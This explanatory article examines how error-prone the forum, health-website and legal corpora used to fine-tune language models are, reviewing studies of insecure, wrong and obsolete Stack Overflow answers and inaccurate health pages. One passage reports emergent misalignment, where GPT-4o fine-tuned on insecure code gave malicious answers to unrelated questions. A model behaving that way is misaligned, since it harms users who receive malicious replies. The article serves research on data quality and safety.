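# How error-prone are the real corpora used to specialize language models?

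## What are these corpora, and what does an error rate in them mean?

A language model is a computer program that learns to continue text from very large amounts of it. General models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn from writing on almost every subject. To make a model for programming, medicine, law or tax, developers often train a general one further on a corpus (a collection of text) from that field. Much of this text comes from question-and-answer sites, health websites and government publications, and some of it is wrong, insecure or out of date. Researchers have checked samples of such sources and reported error rates, the share of pages, answers, code snippets or claims that they judged wrong. Other researchers have trained models on data with a known fraction of wrong answers and recorded when the models' behaviour got worse. Whether the two sets of numbers can be compared depends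 on how developers build the corpora and what the checkers counted.

### How a general model becomes a specialist

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, where it learns to predict the next word across a vast body of unstructured text. It then goes through instruction tuning, a far smaller stage that trains it on pairs of instructions and responses. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) argue in *FineInstructions* that this stage mostly teaches a model to follow instructions and respond in a certain style, because the instruction sets are too small to add much knowledge.

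Specialization can extend either stage. In continued pretraining, a developer trains a finished model to predict the next word of court opinions, medical articles or programming threads. The model learns from all of the text, including a bad answer and the comment that corrects it, because nothing marks one passage as the question and another as the approved answer.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses pairs of a prompt and the answer the model should learn to give. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁ to y_T (a token is a word or part of a word), the usual training loss is

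L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model assigns to each token of the example answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. After every small batch of pairs, the training program adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that lowers L, which makes the example answers more probable. Instruction tuning has the same objective, as *StatLLaMA* (2026), an account of a model specialized in statistics, points out; only the data differ. The formula has no term for truth. If the example answer is wrong, training makes the wrong answer more probable by exactly the same procedure.

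In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) built training sets that show the difference clearly. They had a model write 6,000 user questions in each of several fields, then write a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. In one legal example, a Virginia resident is considering an ancestry DNA test and worries about how the authorities might use the result. The answers are condensed below.

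| Version | Content of the answer |
|---|---|
| Correct | A federal act, GINA, limits the use of genetic data in health insurance and employment, but does not cover life, disability or long-term-care insurance. Testing companies typically require a subpoena or court order before they release data to the police. |
| Obviously wrong | Police have unrestricted access to every ancestry database, and no law protects the customer. |
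| Subtly wrong | A Virginia law bars police from the data without the customer's signed consent, even with a warrant. GINA forbids every kind of insurer from considering genetics. |

Each pair consists of the question and one of these answers. The subtly wrong answer cites real legislation and sounds competent, and a layperson would have little chance of catching the error.

Errors of this sort can pass into a model. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) describes an audit of a small advice model that had become less reliable after fine-tuning. For each of four errors in the model's answers, the audit found the same kind of error in the training answers, which another language model had written. One training answer suggested that international students who had lived in Australia for more than 12 months might be eligible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. International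 students are generally not eligible. The fine-tuned model also wrongly suggested that they could qualify after a period of residence, though it gave a different period. Because the audit started with known errors in the model's answers and then looked for similar ones in the training data, it cannot show how often a wrong training answer leads to a wrong output.

Training on wrong data can also change how a model behaves outside the field of that data. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data behaves harmfully or maliciously on unrelated questions. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with insecure answers, and the model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that neither secure code nor insecure code framed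 as educational had this effect, so the flaws in the code cannot be the whole explanation. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) call a change emergent misalignment only if both the question and the harmful content lie outside the training field, and the change is more than a loss of ability. By that definition, a model that gives bad medical advice after training on bad medical advice is not emergently misaligned. They also warn that reported rates vary with the test questions, the automated judge and the cut-off scores, which also affects experiments with mixtures of good and bad data.

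### Where the text comes from

For programming, the best-documented source is Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow and for years published "dumps", complete copies of what its users had written. *The Pile* (2021), an early open pretraining corpus, included them to try to make models better at answering questions. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) describe in detail how they turned the dumps into documents for *The Common Pile v0.1*, an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed text. Stack Exchange stopped posting official dumps to the Internet Archive in July 2024, so they combined the last of those with copies that volunteers uploaded in December. Each document contains one question, all of its answers, and the comments on both. The answer that the asker accepted comes first, and the others follow in order of votes. An unpopular wrong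 answer therefore stays in the document, below the better-rated ones, unless a later filter removes it.

*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), the paper behind a family of code models, reports 11.4 million Stack Overflow questions with their answers, over 10 billion tokens in all, after the developers dropped questions with fewer than three answers. They also found that format errors in the dump had attached many answers to the wrong question, and built a filter to catch them. They had a language model rate 20,000 question-answer pairs, used the 10,000 best as good examples, and made bad examples by pairing answers from the rest with other questions at random. A filter built on these examples should be good at catching answers that belong to another question, but much worse at catching wrong answers that fit the question.

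Even so, Stack Overflow is a small part of a code model's training data. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) puts the Stack v2, which is mainly source code, at approximately 900 billion tokens, about ninety times as much as Stack Overflow. An error rate for Stack Overflow answers applies to the text in which people explain code to each other, not to the code in public repositories.

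Fine-tuning sets draw on Stack Exchange at very different scales. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) describes a set of more than 10 million question-answer pairs, with upvote counts and a label for the accepted answer. LIMA has about 1,000 pairs. According to *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025), its makers curated them from Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and the discussion site Reddit, and wrote some themselves. A site-wide error rate is a reasonable first guess for the larger set, but it is close to useless for LIMA because its makers chose the pairs for their quality.

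A corpus can also list a forum as a source without taking any answers from it. Patel and colleagues collected about 21.5 million user queries from places such as Stack Exchange, Reddit and a medical forum, and turned them into some 18 million question templates. They then took the answers from web documents, copying at least 80 percent of each answer from the page. This method keeps out the forums' wrong answers but lets in wrong statements from web pages.

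In medicine, a much-copied example is ChatDoctor, a chat model based on Meta's LLaMA. Li, Li and colleagues (*ChatDoctor*, 2023) collected around 100,000 exchanges between patients and doctors from the consultation site HealthCareMagic for training, and about 10,000 from another site, iCliniq, for testing. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of clinical text, counts 111,996 and 7,231 records in the released files. Li and colleagues removed very short conversations automatically and replies with errors by hand, but they do not report how many faulty replies they found. That number would have directly measured the error rate in a real fine-tuning source.

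For law, Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022), in *Pile of Law*, assembled about 256 gigabytes of text from 35 sources, with a focus on the United States. Court opinions and filings make up more than half of it, and the rest includes statutes, regulations, contracts and agency decisions. They also wanted questions and answers in plain English, which they took from two Reddit forums, r/legaladvice and r/legaladviceofftopic. Because of "the risk of encoding incorrect legal advice", they kept only threads in which at least one answer had more than eight net upvotes, and dropped posts with profanity. Upvotes show what readers liked, and most readers of a legal advice forum are not lawyers, so the filter probably removes careless answers more reliably than plausible wrong ones.

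Official text can be copied accurately and still be out of date. The Common Pile has 6.7 million court cases, from a record that spans 365 years, and over 2.7 million documents from the US Government Publishing Office. A court opinion from 1890 can be a bad guide to the law today. Henderson and colleagues also caution that one of their official sources, the memos in which government lawyers advise the US president, offers good examples of legal analysis but should not be treated as ground truth.

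### What the licensing deals reveal

Since 2024 the large AI companies have also paid for access. Stack Overflow (2024) announced a partnership on May 6 of that year that gives OpenAI the site's content through a paid interface called OverflowAPI. The companies promise an "accurate and vetted data foundation" in both that announcement and OpenAI's *API Partnership with Stack Overflow* (2024). They also describe showing Stack Overflow content in ChatGPT, which requires only lookup, not training, but the trade publication ITPro reported that OpenAI would train its models on the data.

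Reddit made a similar agreement with OpenAI later that month. TechSpot noted that the joint announcement gave no financial terms. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR, 2025) puts Reddit's earlier contract with Google at $60 million a year and gives an estimate of around $70 million for the one with OpenAI. OpenAI also made a deal with Dotdash Meredith, whose titles include the consumer health site Verywell Health (Fortune, 2024).

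Details about the training data matter more than the undisclosed prices, but as far as the public record shows, none of these companies has disclosed which posts or articles are used, at which stage, after what filtering, or how many of the answers anyone has checked. "Vetted" on Stack Overflow can mean that other users voted on an answer. Estimates of what commercial models learn from such sites therefore have to start from the public sites and the open datasets.

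### Five ways a text can be wrong

The simplest case is a statement that was never true anywhere. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned models on wrong answers and printed samples of the output, including the claim that home insurers do not cover fire damage.

Outdated text was correct when it was written. Another output in the same collection contained the claim that US patents go to the first person to invent. That was the rule until 2013, when the country began favouring the first inventor to file. A 2009 forum answer explaining the old rule was accurate when posted, but anyone who relies on it now could lose a patent.

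An incomplete text leaves out something the reader needs. For example, someone in Virginia who plans to buy life insurance might learn only that GINA restricts how health insurers and employers use genetic data. The statement is true, but the reader could end up without a policy because of what it omits.

Some text does what the asker wanted but is unsafe to use. Ouyang and colleagues show a program for support tickets that pastes whatever the customer types directly into a database command. The program works, but it also lets an attacker run their own database commands, a weakness known as SQL injection.

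Finally, an answer can be correct in one jurisdiction and wrong in another. In Germany, the authorities automatically seal virtually all criminal records after a set time, as Henderson and colleagues report, whereas US federal courts almost never remove a criminal case from the public record. A German lawyer's correct answer about whether a record will be sealed would therefore be wrong for a user in Ohio, and if the training pair omits the country, the model can't learn from it where the answer applies.

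The categories overlap, and few studies count all five. A security scanner run on code snippets finds unsafe code but misses code that computes the wrong result. A doctor who compares a web page with a guideline may or may not count omissions as errors. Two studies of the same website can therefore report very different error rates even if neither made a mistake.

### What goes into an error rate

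An error rate depends on the unit being counted. Suppose a website has ten answers, each with ten claims, one of them wrong. Then 10 percent of the claims are wrong, but 100 percent of the answers are wrong if one wrong claim is enough to fail an answer. The rate per website is also 100 percent, but it is based on a single site. SFT experiments count training pairs, so the nearest equivalent in a real source is the whole answer, and rates per claim or per site need conversion before they can be compared with an experiment.

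An error rate also depends on how researchers sample the answers. They may draw answers at random, take the most viewed ones, or type a question into a search engine and check the first results. The last two methods favor what readers tend to see. A scraper collects everything, including pages that nobody visits, and the developer's filters then change the mix. For example, a random sample of r/legaladvice would include many threads that Henderson and colleagues threw out. Li and colleagues used stratified sampling on iCliniq to cover the range of medical specialties, but this method can give a rare specialty more weight than it has on the site.

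The size of the checked sample also matters. If a checker finds 20 wrong answers in a random sample of 100, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 12 to 28 percent. That range can include many of the error rates that experimenters treat as separate conditions.

Judging a text wrong also requires a reference standard to compare it with, such as a clinical guideline, a statute or a list of known security weaknesses. A weak standard can make the result nearly meaningless. To test ChatDoctor, Li and colleagues treated the replies of iCliniq's doctors as the truth and measured how closely the model's answers matched them in meaning. ChatDoctor scored 0.845 and ChatGPT 0.841. If an iCliniq doctor was mistaken, a model would have scored higher by repeating the mistake than by correcting it. The checker must also choose the date of the standard.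 An answer about patents that was right under the law of 2009 can be wrong under today's law, which is the one that matters for training.

People who apply the same standard still disagree, so careful studies use several raters and report their agreement. A common measure is Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is the average share of rater pairs that agree on an item and Pₑ is the share expected from chance alone. The correction for chance matters most when errors are rare. Suppose raters call 90 percent of answers correct and agree 95 percent of the time. Chance would already produce agreement of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so κ is only 0.72.

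Ouyang and colleagues report high agreement (κ = 0.86) among three experts who sorted training examples into correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. However, when discussing limitations, they describe the correctness labels as "OpenAI-provided", and it is hard to tell from the paper how the two statements fit together. Raters probably also agree more easily on answers written to be wrong than on the half-right, partly outdated replies common in real forums. A high κ also cannot rule out shared mistakes. For example, three raters who had all missed the 2013 change in patent law would agree that the outdated answer was correct.

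## How often is programming Q&A wrong, insecure or out of date?

Stack Overflow's public dumps make its answers easy to study. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, searched the literature up to 2023 and found 42 papers on security flaws or bugs in the site's code snippets. Most of the well-known error rates concern security, probably because a checker can recognize a weak cipher without knowing what the asker wanted. But security is a small part of the site, so these rates can't be generalized to the rest of it. Croft, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Developers' Discussions about Security Challenges*, searched over 11 million question threads in 50 programming languages and analysed 143,498 security threads in the 15 most popular languages, a little over 1 percent of the threads searched.

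### Security code in Java and Android answers

In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied Java answers on Stack Overflow. They filtered the site by question tags, then used a program called Baker to find code that calls a security library. This produced 25,855 snippets, too many to read, so they kept only those with at least one near-copy among the others. They read all 8,690 of these and checked them against a fixed list of rules. A snippet was insecure if, for example, it accepted any certificate (the file with which a website proves its identity), encrypted data with the outdated cipher DES, or protected passwords with MD5, a scrambling function that attackers can break.

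Almost two thirds of the snippets were unrelated to security. The rest came from 1,429 answers, of which 644, or 45 percent, contained at least one insecure snippet. The share varied widely by topic, with 70 percent for SSL/TLS, the protocols that encrypt web traffic, and 6 percent for public-key encryption. If the irrelevant answers are counted as harmless, the insecure share falls to 644 of 3,562, or 18 percent, even though all of those answers had passed both filters.

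Sampling only duplicated code may raise the measured rate of insecure code. Groups of insecure copies had 3.8 members on average, compared with 3.0 for secure copies, so this method is somewhat more likely to find insecure code. Answers in the sample also had more views than those left out. However, a model trained on the dump will be trained on every copy unless the developer removes duplicates. The largest insecure group had 32 copies of code that switches off certificate checks. Only one of those answers included a warning against using it in a real product, and 25 had no warning in the text or the comments.

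In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) examined every Android post in the March 2016 dump. They found 1,360 distinct security-related snippets in the answers. Two reviewers labelled each snippet by hand, and a third settled conflicts. They judged 420 (31 percent) insecure. A classifier trained on these labels classified 30 percent of the snippets from questions as insecure.

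The gap between 31 and 45 percent comes mostly from how the studies counted. The Android reviewers put 342 snippets that had no bearing on security in the secure group. Without those, 420 of 1,018 snippets are insecure, or 41 percent. The agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Java study took its rules from the Android study and would share any mistake in them. In another data set from the same line of work, drawn from the March 2018 dump and labelled by a classifier, Jallow and Bugiel count 3,992 insecure snippets among the 6,049 from answers, or 66 percent.

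These rates are all for code that calls a security library, so a rate of 30 or 45 percent does not describe Android answers in general. In the 2016 dump, 744,166 Android answers contained code, and the 420 insecure snippets amount to about one for every 1,800 of those answers. The reviewers did not check the other answers, which may well have different faults.

Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues also searched 1,305,820 free Android apps for the snippets and found an insecure one in 196,403 of them, or 15 percent. One snippet that accepts every certificate appeared in 180,388 apps, while all the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941. The 15 percent therefore mainly measures how widely one snippet spread, rather than the error rate of Stack Overflow. The researchers also could not prove that developers had copied the snippets from Stack Overflow rather than from another source.

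### Do votes and views point to safe answers?

Fischer, Wang and colleagues compared the secure and insecure Java answers on several measures of popularity. Insecure answers had an average score (upvotes minus downvotes) of 14, against 5 for secure ones, and their threads had about 36,600 views, against 18,700. However, the statistical tests don't support the conclusion that users prefer insecure code. The p-value for scores was 0.97, so there was no sign of a general difference. A few very popular insecure answers probably account for the higher average.

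The difference in views was statistically significant but small. The researchers measured its size with Cliff's delta,

δ = P(a > b) − P(a < b)

where a is the view count of a randomly chosen insecure answer and b that of a randomly chosen secure one. They found δ = 0.10. If ties are rare, the insecure answer has more views in about 55 percent of such pairs and fewer in 45 percent, which is close to a coin toss.

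Acceptance by the asker was no help either. Of 536 accepted answers in the sample, 239 were insecure, or 45 percent, the same as for the whole sample. Reputation, the points that users earn when others vote for their posts, did a little better. Users with at least 20,000 points wrote 208 of the answers, and 71 of those were insecure, or 34 percent. For everyone else the rate works out at 47 percent. The researchers conclude that reputation does not identify safe answers, and a failure rate of one in three among the site's most trusted users supports them, but their own numbers suggest that it carries some information. (Their introduction gives a different count for trusted users, 26 insecure answers out of 72, which is a similar share from a much smaller group.)

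The Android study also found similar average scores for insecure answers (4.4) and secure ones (4.8), although the insecure ones had nearly twice as many views. A developer who keeps only high-scoring answers for training should therefore expect roughly the same share of security-related code to be insecure as in the unfiltered data. Snippets with a security warning in the comments appeared in more apps than snippets without one, perhaps because popular answers attract both comments and copying.

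### Python, C and C++

According to Jallow and Bugiel, Akond Rahman and colleagues collected all the answers to 10,861 questions linked from Python code on GitHub. They searched the code in those answers for the names of functions that programmers are known to use insecurely. In 18.1 percent of the questions, at least one answer contained a match. Questions had about four answers on average, so the rate per answer must be lower. Among accepted answers, it was 9.8 percent. The rate per snippet was lower still, at about 0.7 percent. This comes from adding the counts for code injection, weak ciphers, insecure connections and unsafe data loading, which total 3,660 among 529,054 snippets.

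Text matching can also flag an answer that mentions a risky function only to explain why nobody should use it, and it misses any flaw that has no telltale name to match.

Verdi, Sami and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples*, relied on human reviewers instead. They too kept only answers that GitHub projects link to. After grouping exact copies, they had 2,056 different snippets from 1,325 answers. The reviewers read one snippet from each group and found 99 vulnerable, or 4.8 percent. The paper reports the 99 as coming from 72,483 snippets, which would be 0.14 percent, but that total includes every stored version of every answer, many of them identical.

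Even that number is uncertain. Three reviewers with training in C++ security first marked 498 snippets as possibly vulnerable, nearly a quarter of the total, but their agreement before discussion was low (Fleiss' kappa of 0.26). A professor and 12 graduate students then settled the cases by majority vote. The answers were also far from typical, with an average score above 82 and more than 95,000 views. The team reviewed old versions along with current ones, so some of the 99 flaws may have been gone from the live site and would not appear in a training corpus built from the latest dump.

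A much larger study, by Haoxiang Zhang and colleagues, checked 646,716 C and C++ snippets from the December 2018 data using Cppcheck, a static analyser that looks for faults in code without running it. It reported weaknesses in 11,748 snippets, or 1.8 percent. Both this study and the one by Verdi and colleagues used the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of types of software weakness, as their reference standard. Although they also examined the same language family, their reported rates differ by a factor of more than two.

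### Wrong use of a library

Insecure code usually works, but other code in answers may fail. To find such code, Tianyi Zhang and colleagues checked how Java answers use application programming interfaces (APIs), the functions that a software library offers to other programs. Many of these functions have to be used in a certain way. For instance, a program that opens a file should close it again and handle the case where the file does not exist. The researchers learned the usual patterns from code on GitHub and compared Stack Overflow examples with them. *Analyzing and Supporting Adaptation of Online Code Examples* (2019) gives their result as potential API misuse in 31 percent of posts. Verdi and colleagues give it as 31 percent of snippets, and add that the misuses could cause crashes or leave resources such as files open.

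These misuses are only "potential" because common practice on GitHub is a reasonable standard but not the same as correctness. People often leave error handling out of examples to keep them short, so a three-line answer showing how to open a file may be just what the asker needed and still count as a misuse. In the terms used earlier, many of these answers are incomplete rather than false.

Campos and colleagues ran ESLint, a program that checks code against a set of rules, on 336,643 JavaScript snippets from accepted answers and reported that every one broke a rule. But 82.9 percent of the violations were matters of style, such as missing semicolons or the wrong kind of quotation mark. Only 6,303 were in the category "possible errors", so at most 1.9 percent of the snippets had one. Jallow and Bugiel reran the original data and found that 45.5 percent of the snippets had broken no rule.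 ESLint had failed to parse them, and Campos and colleagues had counted this as a violation.

None of these methods tests whether an answer solves the asker's problem. Measuring how often answers fail to do so would require rebuilding the asker's setup and running the code for a random sample of answers from the site. The closest available measurement here is the 31 percent figure for API misuse, which covers only Java.

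### Answers that went out of date

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, looked for answers that readers had called obsolete. They searched comments in the August 2017 data dump for the words "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" and "out of date", and dropped cases where the question or an answer used the same word. This left 52,177 answers. They checked 669 of these and found that about a quarter were false positives.

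Stack Overflow had some 23 million answers at the time, so the confirmed share would be around 0.17 percent. The share was higher in fast-moving fields, but even in the worst category, answers about the web platform Node.js, it was only 0.36 percent before any correction for false alarms. These figures are much too low to be estimates of how much of the site is out of date, because the method finds an obsolete answer only if a reader noticed the problem and commented on it using one of four expressions. In 58.4 percent of cases, someone pointed out the problem within a day of the answer, which suggests that the answer was already obsolete when its author wrote it. The search probably misses answers that became obsolete years later, when fewer people were reading them closely.

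In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on readers. Internet protocols are defined in numbered documents called RFCs, and an official list records which RFCs have been replaced by newer ones. The researchers found 21,591 answers that mention an RFC. In 10,793 of these (50 percent), the RFC had been replaced by May 2018, and only 611 of those answers had an update to the new version. The 50 percent figure probably overstates how many answers are out of date, because a new version of a protocol often keeps most of the old one, and an answer that cites the old version can still be right. The researchers also tested all 5.5 million links in answers and found that 11.9 percent no longer worked.

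The true rate for the site lies somewhere between 0.17 and 50 percent, a range too wide to be a useful estimate. The study does show that users rarely repair an answer after a complaint. In a hand-checked sample of 669 obsolete answers, users had updated 20.5 percent. *Characterizing Architecture Related Posts and Their Usefulness in Stack Overflow* (2023) cites a survey with a similar result. Half of the top answerers knew of obsolete code examples, but users rarely or never fixed them.

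Zhang and colleagues judged that 63.8 percent of the obsolete answers in the sample still worked for people with older software. For example, one commenter described an answer as obsolete from version 3 of the web framework Rails, so the answer was still good advice for anyone on version 2. A training pair made from the question and the answer would omit that comment and the version limit it gave.

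Some answers became insecure as they aged. Among the Java answers from 2008 and 2009, Fischer, Wang and colleagues found 17 insecure ones. Most of these relied on techniques that researchers did not show to be broken until 2011 and 2012, so the advice was acceptable when it was written. Later answers are less excusable, because recommendations of MD5 peaked in 2014, two years after the Flame malware had exploited its weakness.

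### What happened when the studies were repeated

Jallow and Bugiel chose six of the 42 papers and tested whether their findings still held on later versions of the data. They report that four sets of results changed and two remained stable.

| Original study | Finding on the original data | Finding on later data |
|---|---|---|
| C and C++, Cppcheck | 11,748 snippets with a weakness (2018) | 30,254 (2022) |
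| C, C++ and Android, edited posts | 1.9% of posts insecure (2020) | 2.9% (2022) |
| Python, text matching | 18.1% of questions have an insecure answer (2018) | 4.9% (2022) |
| JavaScript, ESLint | Every snippet breaks a rule (2018) | All but nine do (2022) |
| Android security snippets | 2,370 traced snippets with labels (2016) | 9 changed from insecure to secure (2023) |
| Java security snippets | 16,343 snippets with labels (2018) | 8 labels changed (2023) |

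The Cppcheck count rose by 157 percent, and Jallow and Bugiel conclude that Stack Overflow now contains proportionally more vulnerable code. Their own appendix points to another explanation. They could not obtain the language filter that the original team had used, so they left it out, and they replaced the scanner with a newer version. Dropping the filter alone raised the count on the 2018 data from 11,748 to 16,533. They then ran both scanner versions on both data sets, with these results:

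| Snippets with a weakness | 2018 data | 2022 data |
|---|---|---|
| Cppcheck 1.86 | 16,533 | 20,450 |
| Cppcheck 2.13 | 24,699 | 30,254 |

The newer scanner finds about 50 percent more weaknesses than the older one in the same code. Newer data adds only 22 to 24 percent, while the number of C and C++ snippets with at least five lines grew by 29.5 percent over the same period. The site had more weak code in 2022 because it had more code overall. The share of those snippets in which the newer scanner found a weakness fell slightly, from 3.4 to 3.2 percent.

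The appendix also gives reason to doubt the original 1.8 percent, which counts as clean every fragment that Cppcheck rejected. Cppcheck can only analyse code that it can parse, and many answers contain fragments. It accepted 170,974 snippets in the 2018 data as valid C or C++, and the 16,533 weak snippets are 9.7 percent of that number.

Something similar happened with DICOS, a tool by Hong and colleagues that looks for insecure code by comparing the first and last versions of a post. Jallow and Bugiel had to fix several bugs in the published program before they could use it. On the original 2020 data, the fixed program flagged 26,550 posts, more than twice the 12,458 that Hong and colleagues had reported, so most of the increase appeared before any new data was added. When Jallow and Bugiel checked samples of the flagged posts from 2022 by hand, only 11 percent were insecure, compared with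 91 percent in the original paper. At that precision, the 2.9 percent in the table would fall to about 0.3 percent. Jallow and Bugiel attribute the loss of accuracy to changes in Stack Overflow's code, but the program itself seems a more likely cause, because the count also jumped on unchanged data.

The Python result is the hardest to explain. Here the published program reproduced the original figures on the old data, so the method should be sound. Yet the number of questions with an insecure answer fell from about 1,970 to about 590, while the number of questions that met the criteria rose. New answers could lower the percentage but not the count, so either users edited or deleted many of the insecure answers, or the newer data set differs in some way that affects the search. The second explanation is more plausible because the number of matching snippets also fell by more than half, from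 529,054 to 239,575, although the number of answers rose by 61 percent. Until someone traces individual answers through both versions, neither 18.1 nor 4.9 percent is a reliable figure for Python.

Jallow and Bugiel traced individual snippets from the two studies of security libraries. The original classifiers were not available, so they looked up the labelled snippets in the September 2023 dump and read every edit. Of the 2,370 Android snippets they could find, nine had changed from insecure to secure in seven years. This is strong evidence that users hardly ever fix insecure cryptographic code, but weaker evidence that the rate of around 30 percent still holds, because Jallow and Bugiel could not classify newer snippets. They counted 24,767 new answers with relevant tags after the 2016 study, compared with 28,267 posts with those tags before it.

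The date of a dump therefore affects its error rate, because new answers change the mix, edits remove a few old faults, and advances in attacks turn sound advice into bad advice even if the text stays the same. Where the replication allows a comparison with the same tool on both dates, as with Cppcheck, the date affects the rate much less than the tool and the denominator do. This gives some support for applying the older rates to a recent corpus such as the Common Pile, whose Stack Exchange text is newer than the data in any of these studies.

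Most of a code model's training data comes from repositories, and the evidence on how forum errors reach them comes from counting copied snippets. Verdi and colleagues traced their 99 vulnerable C++ snippets to 2,859 GitHub projects. This shows how widely a flaw can spread, but the study didn't check the rest of the files, so it doesn't give an error rate for repository code. A flawed snippet can enter a corpus once from the forum and again from each project that copied it, and the project copies lack the forum comments in which a reader may have pointed out the flaw.

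## How often are health websites and health forums wrong?

Researchers who measure errors in medical advice mostly compare each page with a clinical guideline by hand, so their samples are small, usually between a few dozen and a few hundred websites. Most find pages with a search engine, so their error rates describe what patients are likely to see rather than what a scraper collects. They usually assess whole websites or pages, which are larger units than the answers and snippets in the programming studies.

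### What the systematic reviews found

The systematic review *Quality of web-based information about the coronavirus disease 2019* (Stern, Georgsson and Carlsson, 2022) covered 22 studies of websites and videos from the first year of the pandemic. Only six studies checked accuracy, by comparing the information with scientific literature or health agency guidelines. Four of them found inaccurate statements on 28 to 58 percent of websites, and the other two found them on fewer than 10 percent.

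These percentages count every site with at least one inaccurate statement, so they don't measure how much of the text was wrong. The assessments may also be unreliable. The 22 studies did not report the qualifications of 33 of their 46 assessors, and none reported whether the assessors knew who had published a page. An assessor who knew may have judged a health ministry's page more leniently than the same text on a blog.

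*Content accuracy and readability of dietary advice available on webpages* (Fappa and Micheli, 2024) reviewed 29 studies. It reports that 16 to 45.5 percent of websites about healthy nutrition contained information that conflicted with guidance, as did 54 to 94 percent of websites about weight loss.

The healthy-nutrition range comes from three studies that measured different things. The 45.5 percent figure is from Karen Davison, who compared websites with Canadian standards and searched with Netscape Navigator 2.0, a browser from 1996. The 16 percent figure is from Sidnell and Nestel, and counts only pages on diet in pregnancy that were entirely inaccurate. Storr and colleagues used similar categories to study pregnancy advice, and Ostry and colleagues did the same for healthy eating in general.

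| Share of pages or sites | Ostry and colleagues | Storr and colleagues | Sidnell and Nestel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 31.0% | 39.7% | 18% |
| Mixed | 24.8% | 22.8% | 64% |
| Inaccurate | 10.3% | 37.5% | 16% |
| No relevant advice | 33.9% | not reported | 2% |
| Mixed or inaccurate | 35.1% | 60.3% | 80% |

The study with the lowest figure in the review's range also has the largest share of pages with some fault. The 10.3 percent from Ostry and colleagues is below the range. The last row is more useful for a training corpus, because a model trained on a page with both right and wrong statements learns from both.

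The weight-loss figures, 54 percent from English-language sites and 94 percent from Spanish ones, count "unsubstantiated claims". Such claims may be false or just untested, so these percentages are not comparable with those for healthy nutrition.

The abstract of the same review gives 49.6 percent as the upper end for diets other than weight loss. That number matches the share of websites on diets for kidney disease that scored poorly on DISCERN in a study by Lambert and colleagues. DISCERN is a 16-question form that covers such things as whether a text names its sources and describes the risks of a treatment, so a page can score poorly without making a false statement. In the same study, 73.2 percent of the pages contained accurate information.

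*Quality and accuracy of online nutrition-related information* (Denniss, Lindberg and McNaughton, 2023) reviewed 64 studies of websites and social media, 47 of which assessed accuracy. It classed accuracy as poor in 23 of the 47, or 49 percent. This is a share of studies, so it does not mean that half of online nutrition information is wrong. A study went into the "poor" group if its authors' overall tone was cautious or unfavourable. When a second reviewer independently classified a fifth of the studies, the two reviewers agreed on 76 percent. The result is therefore weak evidence about how many pages contain errors, though it is good evidence that researchers in this field are worried.

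### When a missing fact counts as an error

Many of these studies give a page a low accuracy score because it leaves something out. For example, *Evaluation of the Accuracy, Credibility, and Readability of Statin-Related Websites* (Ling, de Pieri and colleagues, 2024) scored the first 20 websites that Google returned for "statin" and "statin side effects" (statins are drugs that lower cholesterol) against 20 points that a page ought to cover, drawn from clinical guidelines and other sources. A site earned two marks for covering a point completely, one for covering it partly and none for omitting it. The assessors had a separate symbol for inaccurate information.

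The statin websites scored an average of 14.35 out of 40 for accuracy, or 36 percent. (The abstract gives the maximum as 20, but Wikipedia scored 23.) No site contradicted any of the 20 points, so citing the 36 percent accuracy score on its own would mislead readers, even though it matches the study.

The sites sometimes left out important information. Eighteen of the 20 fully described side effects, but only eight fully covered the rule that pregnant women must not take statins, and seven fully covered interactions with other drugs. Nineteen did not mention that guidelines recommend a low to moderate dose to prevent a first heart attack or stroke.

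Jones, Mukamel and colleagues (2020), in *The costs outweigh the benefits*, looked for false statements directly. They asked 212 students to search the web and advise an imaginary older relative who had a statin prescription. Trained coders then checked 980 usable pages the students had visited, from 231 websites, for 40 items of information. Four of the items were misinformation, such as the claim that statins cause cancer, and 52 sites (22.5 percent) contained at least one of the four. The average was 0.32 per site, which works out to about 1.4 per affected site. The coders agreed perfectly on these items (κ = 1), probably because spotting a specific claim is easier than judging a whole page's accuracy.

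One study found no contradictions and the other found misinformation on more than a fifth of sites, probably in part because they covered different kinds of sites. Ling and colleagues stopped at the top results, while the students visited 72 websites each on average and so got much further from the well-known medical publishers. The checks also differed, and a page claiming that statins cause cancer would not necessarily contradict any of the 20 points on the checklist. Finally, Ling and colleagues checked only 20 sites. Even in a random sample of that size, finding no bad site would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 percent.

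The 22.5 percent figure is probably too low for the sites the students saw, because the coders checked for only four falsehoods. Jones and colleagues also left out message boards such as Reddit, which they warn may have led them to underestimate the negative information the students encountered.

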